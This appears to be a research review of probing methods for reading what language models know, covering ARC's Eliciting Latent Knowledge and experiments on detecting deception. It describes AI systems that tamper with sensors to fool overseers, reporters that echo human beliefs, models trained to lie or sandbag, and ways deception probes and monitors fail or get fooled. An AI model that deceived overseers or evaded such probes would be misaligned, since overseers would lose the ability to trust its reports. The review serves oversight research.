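In their experiments, a language model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer translation achieved almost perfect swaps at every stage, even before training. A linear translation became accurate only as the model did, as one would hope. But it sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so the researchers suspect that it too had learned some of the task.

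The flexible translation failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Like a control task, this test detects memorising, but it may not detect a translation that has learned a general rule. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate about how complex a probe should be was never resolved, and that it now also applies to causal methods.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

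Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say when part of a network represents a property. She proposes that the activations should carry information about the property, that the system should use this information to perform its task, and that the activations should be able to misrepresent the property. She calls these criteria building blocks for a theory, not necessary and sufficient conditions.

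The information criterion is an ordinary probing test. For the use criterion, a researcher makes a change *a* to the activations *h* that raises the uncertainty of probes for the property *Z* and leaves probes for every other property *Y* alone:

H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

Here g_Z(h) and g_Y(h) are the probabilities that the probes assign to the possible labels. The model uses the information if this change makes its output worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability of following "the man with the children". If it uses the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should make it give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switched to "was" instead, its output would be worse for some other reason.

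Amnesic probing only approximates this test. Harding points out that it removes all the linear information about a property when reducing that information would be enough, and that the deleted directions may also carry information about other properties. The doubtful result for dependency labels is probably a case of this.

Both conditions have to hold for every probe that could plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network reads its activations. Harding provisionally suggests that such probes might be linear and no larger than necessary, but leaves the full answer open. Matching how the rest of the network reads its activations is at least a principled reason to limit a probe's capacity. It would also justify a nonlinear probe wherever the later layers read the activations nonlinearly.

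The third criterion concerns misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. She can change the activations so that probes identify the word as a noun, while keeping everything else the same. If the model then accepts the sentence, its original activations misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* objects that this criterion isn't needed to decide what counts as a representation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, though it accepts this for Harding's practical purposes.

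### Whether an overseer should care about use

Explaining a model's decision requires knowing what information the model used. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and a probe can decode the applicant's sex from the model's activations. The model may still have ignored the applicant's sex, as the recurrent network could ignore the letter *c*. Only a causal test could show that sex affected the decision, and only if the test didn't also remove something correlated with sex, such as income.

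An overseer who wants to know about the world can benefit from information that the model doesn't use. If an AI's activations reveal that someone has broken into her computers, she wants to be told, whether or not this affected what the AI did next. Ravichander and colleagues criticize probes but accept that they are useful for finding out what information is available to a further system, however it got there. The overseer's probe is such a system. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept of representation across several fields, takes a stricter view of information inside a single system, arguing that putting information into a decodable format may not make it a representation if no other part of the system can access it.

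I think the overseer is right not to require that the model use the information, but she has some reason to prefer information that it does use. Training tends to correct errors in information that affects the model's outputs, but doesn't directly correct errors in other information. Information that nothing has ever depended on is also likely to be a simple leftover from the input, like the *c*, which she could have found by reading the input herself. A fact that takes a lot of computation is unlikely to be in the activations unless computing it was useful at some point in training.

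Information that can be decoded needn't be useful on the current input or at the layer an overseer probes. In the version of Elazar and colleagues' experiment that hid words from BERT, deleting information about where phrases start did the most damage in the middle layers, around layers 5 and 7 of 12. By the last layer, BERT may no longer use this information. An overseer who tested for use only at the last layer would wrongly conclude that BERT had never used it.

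## Limiting the probe when the overseer cannot check the answers

A probe needs labelled examples, and an overseer can label only what people can judge. People can label parts of speech or the colours of Othello discs, but the limit is a serious problem when the probe is meant to detect whether an AI has disabled an alarm without leaving a trace, because anyone who could label such cases wouldn't need the probe.

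The overseer can train the probe on cases she understands and hope that it also gives the right answers on the cases she doesn't. But several rules may fit all her labels and still disagree about the cases she can't judge. The limit on the probe's capacity then has to select the right rule, as well as stop the probe from computing the answers itself instead of reading them from the model.

### A diamond that only looks safe

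*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known account of this problem. In its example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

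Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or hold a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look as good as if the diamond were safe. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI's search finds ways around them.

The predictor seems to know about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show once it had stopped showing the room. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a probe trained to read the predictor's activations and answer more than one question, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. To get labels, they let a weak AI run the vault. It may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways, so people can always tell what happened.

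### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what this training could produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show how they depend on each other. Given the actions and the start of the video, the predictor calculates how likely each variable is to take each value. They assume people use a Bayes net too, but with familiar things like diamonds and robbers as its variables.

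The direct translator computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

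| What happens | Can a person tell? | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture, which the camera shows going up | Yes | No | No |
| A thief does the same, but the picture goes up between two frames | No | No | Yes |

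The training data contain only cases that people can judge, and both reporters get all of those right. Testing on held-out examples doesn't distinguish the reporters, because the same people label those examples.

Labelling errors favour the simulator. If a thief fools the labellers even once, the simulator copies their mistake, while training penalizes the translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to reduce such errors, such as discarding labels that people aren't sure of and rechecking examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. With 10,000 examples and one error per 100,000 labels, there is about a 90% chance of having no errors. A reporter that needed a billion examples would require far more care. But the researchers mostly set this problem aside, because the two reporters score equally well even when every label is correct.

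Harder examples don't rule out a reporter that simulates a person either. Someone could run the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose she exploits one of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person might think of. An observer who doesn't think of that weakness will say nothing is wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer will get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, will get it right. This reporter still fails if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed people.

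### Short reporters

Since accuracy can't decide between the reporters, Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to what training minimises:

loss on the labels + λ × penalty

The penalty measures some feature of the reporter other than its answers, and λ sets the penalty's weight. If both reporters have zero loss on the labels, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss for any positive λ.

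One candidate is a penalty on complexity, measured for instance by the sum of the squared weights, and there is a good argument that it favours the translator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, because almost any belief might affect what they conclude from a video, whereas the translator only has to encode how the predictor represents each human concept. If the reporter answers a single question, as an ordinary probe does, the translator needs only the few concepts in that question, but the simulator still needs most of its model of people.

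However, the simulator's length depends only on people, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, a short rule may be enough to count the people in a room. If it represents molecules, atoms or quantum fields, the rule probably has to be longer. As a made-up example, suppose that simulating a person takes 10 million parameters, and that translating takes 0.1% as many parameters as the predictor has. The translator is then smaller than the simulator if the predictor has fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger if it has more.

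Christiano and colleagues work out an example in Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid are alive at each step. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and they explain these counts by objects that drift or flicker. A simulator needs the rules for how these objects behave, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1". A translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. Doubling the number of cells in an object doubles the length of its pattern but may hardly change the rule for its movement, so for large enough objects the simulator is shorter than the translator.

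In a real network, the simulator could be even shorter. A predictor that has learned about people may already represent what they would believe, and the reporter could read that representation directly. A linear probe might find a direction for "a person would think the diamond is there", so even a very small probe could be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mention the same danger for single neurons. They concentrate on simulators that model people from scratch because those would remain a problem even if the reporter could not use the predictor's own model of people.

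### Fast reporters

A penalty on computation has a better chance of working. To predict that the camera will go on showing the diamond, the predictor must already have inferred which of the 100 weaknesses the operator exploited. The translator can read off that result, while the simulator has to start again from the video and check the possibilities one by one. The better the predictor is at this kind of inference, the more computation the translator can save by reusing the result.

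Limiting the probe helps only if the training cases require enough inference. Checking 100 weaknesses takes a fixed amount of work, but a predictor with 10 trillion variables may spread the answer over so many of them that reading it takes longer than checking. The overseer needs problems that the predictor has solved and people can label, but that would take a lot of work to solve again from the video. Decrypting a message without the key would take enough work, and the operator would know the right label if she had encrypted the message herself. But the predictor couldn't decrypt it either, so the translator would fail too and gain no advantage.

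Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone will find such a dataset, and they left this for further research. They would also accept a reporter that isn't fully honest. If the fastest reporter used direct translation even as one of several methods, they think the hardest part of the problem would be solved, because one could then try to separate the translation from the other methods.

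They were particularly hopeful about combining limits on computation with checks for consistency across many inputs. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera, but people think the chance is 1%. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and the two are independent.

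The simulator instead reports what people would believe. When the diamond looks safe, people think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, and they rarely suspect both, because either alone would explain the video. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases and almost never reports both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. An overseer could penalise this negative correlation without knowing what happened in any single case.

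A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but it would have to know where people's predictions go wrong. Learning this might require running the predictor many times, which would take a lot of computation. However, a model only twice as large as the human one might expose enough of the errors, and running it would take almost no computation compared with running a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

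### Early answers

Another penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads. The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera shows. The penalty can count all the computation the predictor did to produce the activations that the reporter reads. It must also count the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the work. In a neural network, this is much like putting a probe on every layer and preferring the earliest layer that works.

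Suppose a thief covers the camera with a fake picture and takes the diamond, and the picture later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator can answer only after the predictor has predicted whether the rip will be visible on camera.

But a predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, and only later take the diamond. When the tampering happens, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will follow, but it can already have established that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training data, the penalty favours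 it.

Early in 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals, several of which limited what the reporter could read. ARC's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") explains that capping the number of activations has nearly the same flaw, since it may take fewer activations to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true. Choosing the activations in advance fails if the predictor stores facts in no fixed place, for example as entries in a growing list. Ordinary probes also have this problem, because they usually read the same layer and position every time.

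Other proposals compressed the predictor's state so that a reporter could answer questions from it but couldn't reconstruct the video. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that simulates people and keeps only what they would believe. The simplest version would have to list every possible world, so ARC wasn't sure such a compressor could be practical.

### When no capacity is right

As before, let *r* be the smallest capacity at which a probe can read the answer from the model, and let *j* be the smallest at which it can predict what the human judge will say. A limit can allow the translator and exclude the simulator only if *r* is less than *j*. Otherwise, a limit below *r* excludes the honest answer, and a limit of *r* or more also lets the probe learn the judge's errors.

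An overseer can get some idea of *j* by training probes to predict what people say about misleading videos. For this she needs to know people's opinions, but not the truth. She still doesn't know *r*, however, and a perfect score on her labels shows only that the probe's capacity is at least the smaller of *r* and *j*.

In later discussion, one of the three authors suggested a possible upper bound on *r*. Suppose we count a model as knowing a fact only if its behaviour depends on the fact and this lowers its loss, much as Harding requires that a system use its information. The knowledge must then be in parts of the model that help lower the loss. There is some hope that a translator's complexity needn't exceed that of those parts by more than an amount that depends only on human concepts.

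Such a bound would matter, because the project would be hopeless if the translator could be arbitrarily large relative to the model. But it would be a very loose limit on a probe. A translator a thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model would still have a billion parameters, far more than most of the probes described so far. The bound also limits only the translator's length, so it gives no reason to expect training to find the translator instead of a shorter simulator.

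### Worst cases and ordinary networks

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter and a breaker describes a situation where it fails. They don't predict that any of these counterexamples will occur. A counterexample can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because they want a training method that works however capable models become and whatever they learn. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

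Their claims about real networks are more tentative. They expect realistic predictors to do something like inference in a Bayes net, along with much else. They also think it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks, since so much of what happens inside them is hard to understand. The success of linear probes is some evidence against this, at least for simple facts.

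If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust an action if any reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where people would see nothing wrong probably isn't just copying people. The method would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

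In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), ARC accepted that current models don't pose hard instances of the problem. It proposed toy versions, such as a small grid on which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond past two cameras. ARC expected that training a classifier would work there, because there is little reason to think that a human simulator would be easier to learn than a translator. Researchers can measure whether a probe trained on easy questions also works on hard ones in today's language models.

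### From penalties to explanations

The same article describes an alternative to penalising reporters, and ARC had by then adopted this alternative almost entirely. The method is to find the normal reason why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, then flag any new case that this reason doesn't explain. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the image still stays the same, but this explanation no longer holds, so the case can be flagged without a labelled example of tampering.

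One needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding them as the most likely main technical risk. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested a range of anomaly detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

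ARC also came to doubt that training can always find an honest reporter. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes the test if, for a randomly chosen *a*, aⁿ − a is divisible by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), whatever the value of *a*. Suppose a network had learned only this test for primes. The network would then be no help in telling 561 from a prime, and training the probe would have to produce a better test. According to the article, people didn't know of such tests until the 1970s.

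If tampering were like this, the article argues, penalties on the reporter would be "complete non-starters", because training couldn't find the honest reporter however well the loss rewarded honesty. The author guesses there is a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. In the bad case, one might reasonably conclude from the probe's failure that the model doesn't know about the tampering, but the diamond could still be gone.

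Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its main goal as explaining why trained networks behave as they do, and so predicting how they will behave in new situations. He gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is practical. He still thinks explanations could help researchers train a model on the causes of what people observe instead of on the observations. But ARC has done little work on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

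*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one ARC researcher, lists detecting abnormal reasons as optional and mostly deferred. He also gives a reason to distrust probes trained only after the network is finished. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore thinks that making a probe robust against an adversary requires watching the network during training, while its structure is still forming.

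## Experiments on factual knowledge and deception in language models

Researchers can test how far to trust a probe with questions they can already answer, withholding some of the answers from the probe. If it fails on questions they can check, an overseer has little reason to rely on it for questions she can't. Factual questions about the world are the easiest to start with.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

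Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models know more facts than they express. Their definition of knowledge is about ranking. Take a question *q* and form every pair of a correct answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *a′*. Let *S* be any method that uses the model to score answers. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to *S*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

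K = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, a′)]

Here Ω is the set of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If K is 1, then by that method the model fully knows the fact.

The definition works for any *S*, so Gekhman and colleagues could use it to compare a model's outputs with its activations. For the outputs, they used the probability that the model generates an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked to judge it. For the activations, they used a linear probe on one layer after the model had read the question and a proposed answer.

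One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
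| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) does so in five and the probe in all eight, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375, 0.625 and 1. However, the probe scores every candidate below 0.5, so an overseer who saw only the correct answer "Volvo Buses" and its score of 0.465 would have rejected it.

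The full study put about 1,700 questions to Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions concerned people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the recorded answer if it was missing. In all 12 combinations of model and type of question, the probe's average K was higher than that of the best output score. The relative difference averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. (A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.57 would be 14%.)

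On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe can improve accuracy only by choosing among answers the model does produce, which limits the gain. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21% to 24%, while adding the recorded answer to the candidates raised it to 32%.

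### What the labels could have taught the probe

The probe trained on labelled answers to 2,000 other questions, so some of its advantage might come from those labels.

The probe can't have learned the test facts from its training questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that nobody asked about in the test was an answer in training. Knowing who wrote one book doesn't help a probe work out who wrote another, and there is no short rule it could learn instead.

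A probe could still do well by learning which answers are common. For example, there are only about 200 national capitals, and some professions are much more common than others. The researchers left out questions about topics like these.

Gekhman and colleagues also worried that a probe might detect whether a question is familiar to the model. Researchers often collect examples by letting a model answer questions and marking the results. Most of the correct answers then come from questions the model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe could separate the two groups by detecting familiarity, which wouldn't help it rank answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained mainly on questions the model got right, and paired each right answer with a wrong one the model had given to the same question.

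Despite these precautions, a probe could still use clues in the form of the answers. The right answers in the training data matched the recorded wording exactly. The wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random and may make its answers less tidy. A probe could learn to score tidy names in the dataset's style higher, and the answers the researchers added by hand are also in that style. This can't explain the whole result, because each question about a spouse had some 200 different wrong answers on average, and many of them were presumably well-formed names. A classifier trained only on surface features of the answers would show how much of the result they explain.

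Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used such a classifier on another task, predicting which conclusions were correct when small models completed logical arguments. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten surface features such as length and completeness scored 0.947, and a probe on the activations scored 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without a probe. A short name offers fewer clues of this kind than a written conclusion, so the result is a reason for caution about Gekhman and colleagues' study but does not refute it.

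### How much was already in the output

To remove such clues, Villuri and colleagues changed the task so that the model only had to answer YES or NO. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, judged whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half each contained one deliberate error. The model answered YES every time, so exactly half of its answers were right. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

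The model's output contained most of the information that the probe found, so the probe's success does not show that the model was hiding it. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a number called a logit for each candidate. The logit for YES minus the logit for NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was positive for every conclusion, but it tended to be larger for valid ones. Subtracting a single constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much. In the 8-billion-weight version of the model, the probe added almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.980 for the logits.

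Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output logits already contain most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. This doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. P(True) comes from the same kind of logits, and subtracting a constant from every logit difference doesn't change a ranking, so the probe's advantage on facts remains after such a correction. Still, an overseer who can see a model's output probabilities should try them before training a probe.

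The probe's score on the logical task came partly from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe scored 0.817 when the model read the conclusions without their premises, and 0.962 when it read both. On errors that swapped two roles in a sentence but kept the same words, the scores were 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so performance on those errors depended mostly on the premises.

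In another task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. Each false claim gave the true end point of some other path, so it couldn't be recognized as false without the list of moves. For paths of four to six moves, the logits scored 0.538 and a probe trained on 1,600 examples scored 0.581. A linear probe evidently couldn't learn to add up the moves itself. For paths of two or three moves, the logits scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which suggests that the model had partly computed the answer.

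One can also test a probe on facts that the model can't have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. In the version with 7 billion weights, the average probe score for correct answers was 80 to 83 out of 100 on material from the training data, and 61 to 64 on events after March 2025, which came too late to be in those data. A probe that depends on the model's knowledge should show a drop like this. But Ye and colleagues kept only recent questions that three sizes of the model got wrong on every attempt, so the questions may also have been harder in other ways.

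In Ye and colleagues' headline comparison, the probe scored 84 on questions about things that the training data mention only once, while the model picked the right option out of four only 54% of the time. The probe's figure is an average score and the model's is an accuracy, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure hidden knowledge. A probe that gave high scores to every answer, right or wrong, would also have a high average. Ye and colleagues caution against comparing the absolute values of the two measures.

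### Alice, Bob and a wrong first digit

In these experiments, the researchers could label training cases much like their test cases. An overseer would have to train her probe on questions she can check, in situations where she trusts the model's answers, and then use it where neither condition holds.

To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 altered models (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a wrong but fairly plausible rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 14 + 23 = 47 and rejects 37. On questions about capitals, he takes the region's largest city to be the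 capital.

The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. On Bob's prompts the two often differ, which reveals what the probe has learned. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as a share of the gap between a bad probe and a good one:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

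The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on Alice's prompts to predict the truth.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It trained probes on activations from pairs of prompts, one ending with each of the two possible answers. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. The average covers subjects with very different results. The same method recovered 92% on which hemisphere a city is in, 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions.

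The activations did contain the missing part. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with the true answers as labels recovered 98% of the gap, so the loss came from training on one kind of prompt and testing on another.

The choice of layer had a large effect. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted what the model was about to say instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95% of the best above-chance performance on the kind of prompt it was trained on. An overseer can apply this rule without any labels from Bob's prompts. The rule worked fairly well in these models, and it resembles Christiano and colleagues' penalty on reporters that answer late.

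Limiting capacity did not determine which answer a probe learned. All seven methods produced linear probes from the same kind of data, but they chose the probe's direction differently, and in the harder test they recovered between 54% and 75% of the gap.

These results are encouraging for an overseer, but Bob is much simpler than a human simulator. His mistakes follow short rules, and the researchers taught them to models that had already learned many of the facts in ordinary training. In most of the experiments, they also changed the models only slightly. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the best method's share in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). The truth might be harder to extract from a model that had learned from the start to predict what people believe.

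### Probes that learned without labels

Mallen and colleagues also tested an older idea for finding the truth without labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had proposed searching for a linear probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one. They added a term that rewards confident answers, since a probe could otherwise meet the first condition by always answering 50%. The method would suit an overseer who can't label anything, except that it still needs a few labels to tell which end of the probe's direction means "true".

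Consistency doesn't identify the truth, because a person who wrongly believes that the diamond is safe will also deny that it is gone. Farquhar and colleagues raised ambiguities of this kind in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some truth probes, which other researchers had trained on labeled statements, failed on the negations of those statements. A probe that classifies "Copper conducts electricity" correctly but gets its negation wrong has not found a direction for truth.

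In Mallen and colleagues' harder test, the unlabelled method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Being able to use such data was supposed to be its advantage. However, it was much more predictable than the labelled probes. If it worked on Alice's easy questions, it nearly always worked on Bob's hard ones too.

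### One probe for every lie

A probe for deception has a somewhat different task from a probe for truth. It has to detect that a model is trying to mislead someone, which the model can do without making a false statement.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential method for training a probe to detect deception. They gave a model a simple fact to state and told it to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last few tokens of each statement to make it harder for the probe to rely on whether the statement was true. The probe transferred well to more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging), with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But it also flagged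 some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied this recipe to Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and for sandbagging it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. They then varied the recipe across 2,000 probes. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in scores, while the layer and the choice of facts each explained less than 3%.

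They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and half-truths, and compared two ways of choosing among the resulting probes:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 | – |
| The single best probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The bottom row is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its score on the same dataset they were reporting. To check how much this matters, they chose the probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated examples of each type of deception and tested the probe meant for that type, which beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types. Matching the probe to the deception therefore helps, probably by less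 than 0.108, but only an overseer who knows what kind of deception to expect can do it.

As with Bob's prompts, the activations contained information that the transferred probes did not detect. Linear probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This shows that the honest and deceptive responses differ in some way that a weighted sum of activations can detect, though the difference may be specific to each dataset.

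Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions in a model's activations that still help detect deception in new settings. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They restricted the probe to small sets of directions, chosen from the 100 along which the role-playing activations varied most. They always fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing data.

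| Directions available to the probe | AUROC, reports about insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model picked from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 picked with labels from the test scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The best sets contained only 8 to 15 directions and came close to probes trained on the test scenarios themselves. The same number of directions chosen by how much the activations vary along them did far worse on both scenarios in the table, so lower capacity improved transfer only with the right directions. The most reliable way to pick those directions used labels that an overseer may not have. The language model needed no such labels because it judged each direction from role-playing examples alone. Its choices closed 78% of the gap to the best set for the insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging.

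### A score below chance

On one of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets, where a model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the original probe scored 0.374. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 0.5, so this much lower score suggests that the probe was tracking something related to deception but scoring it in reverse. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and was asked whether the company had known about a software fault before two crashes. It answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

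*The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. By the end of training, the model lied to the rival every time. A linear truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on last-layer activations from conversations with rivals, an almost complete reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

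The score of 0.006 would be almost perfect if the probe's predictions were reversed. The labels from conversations with allies fit the prescribed answer as well as they fit the truth, but with a rival the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. An overseer who saw only this score might wrongly think that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

The comparison is limited because the probe with the perfect score had about twice as many training examples, including some labelled lies. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is hard to explain by copying. However, none of the models lied reliably in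 that version.

Another experiment in the study used Llama-3.1-8B without special training and gave it various instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording of the instructions, the study compared two truth probes, one trained on conversations with allies under that wording and the other on conversations with allies under a different wording. Both were right about every held-out conversation with an ally. On the same conversations with rivals, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. Both were linear probes on the same layer of the same model, so the overseer could not have chosen between them by limiting capacity or testing them on trusted examples. She would have needed some labelled lies, and she may have none if she hasn't yet caught the model lying.

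### Monitors and tests of knowledge

People also use probes as monitors to decide which of a model's conversations need attention. A monitor has to be accurate enough on the conversations it will check, at an acceptable cost. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model had already worked out the answer or the probe learned the task from its labels.

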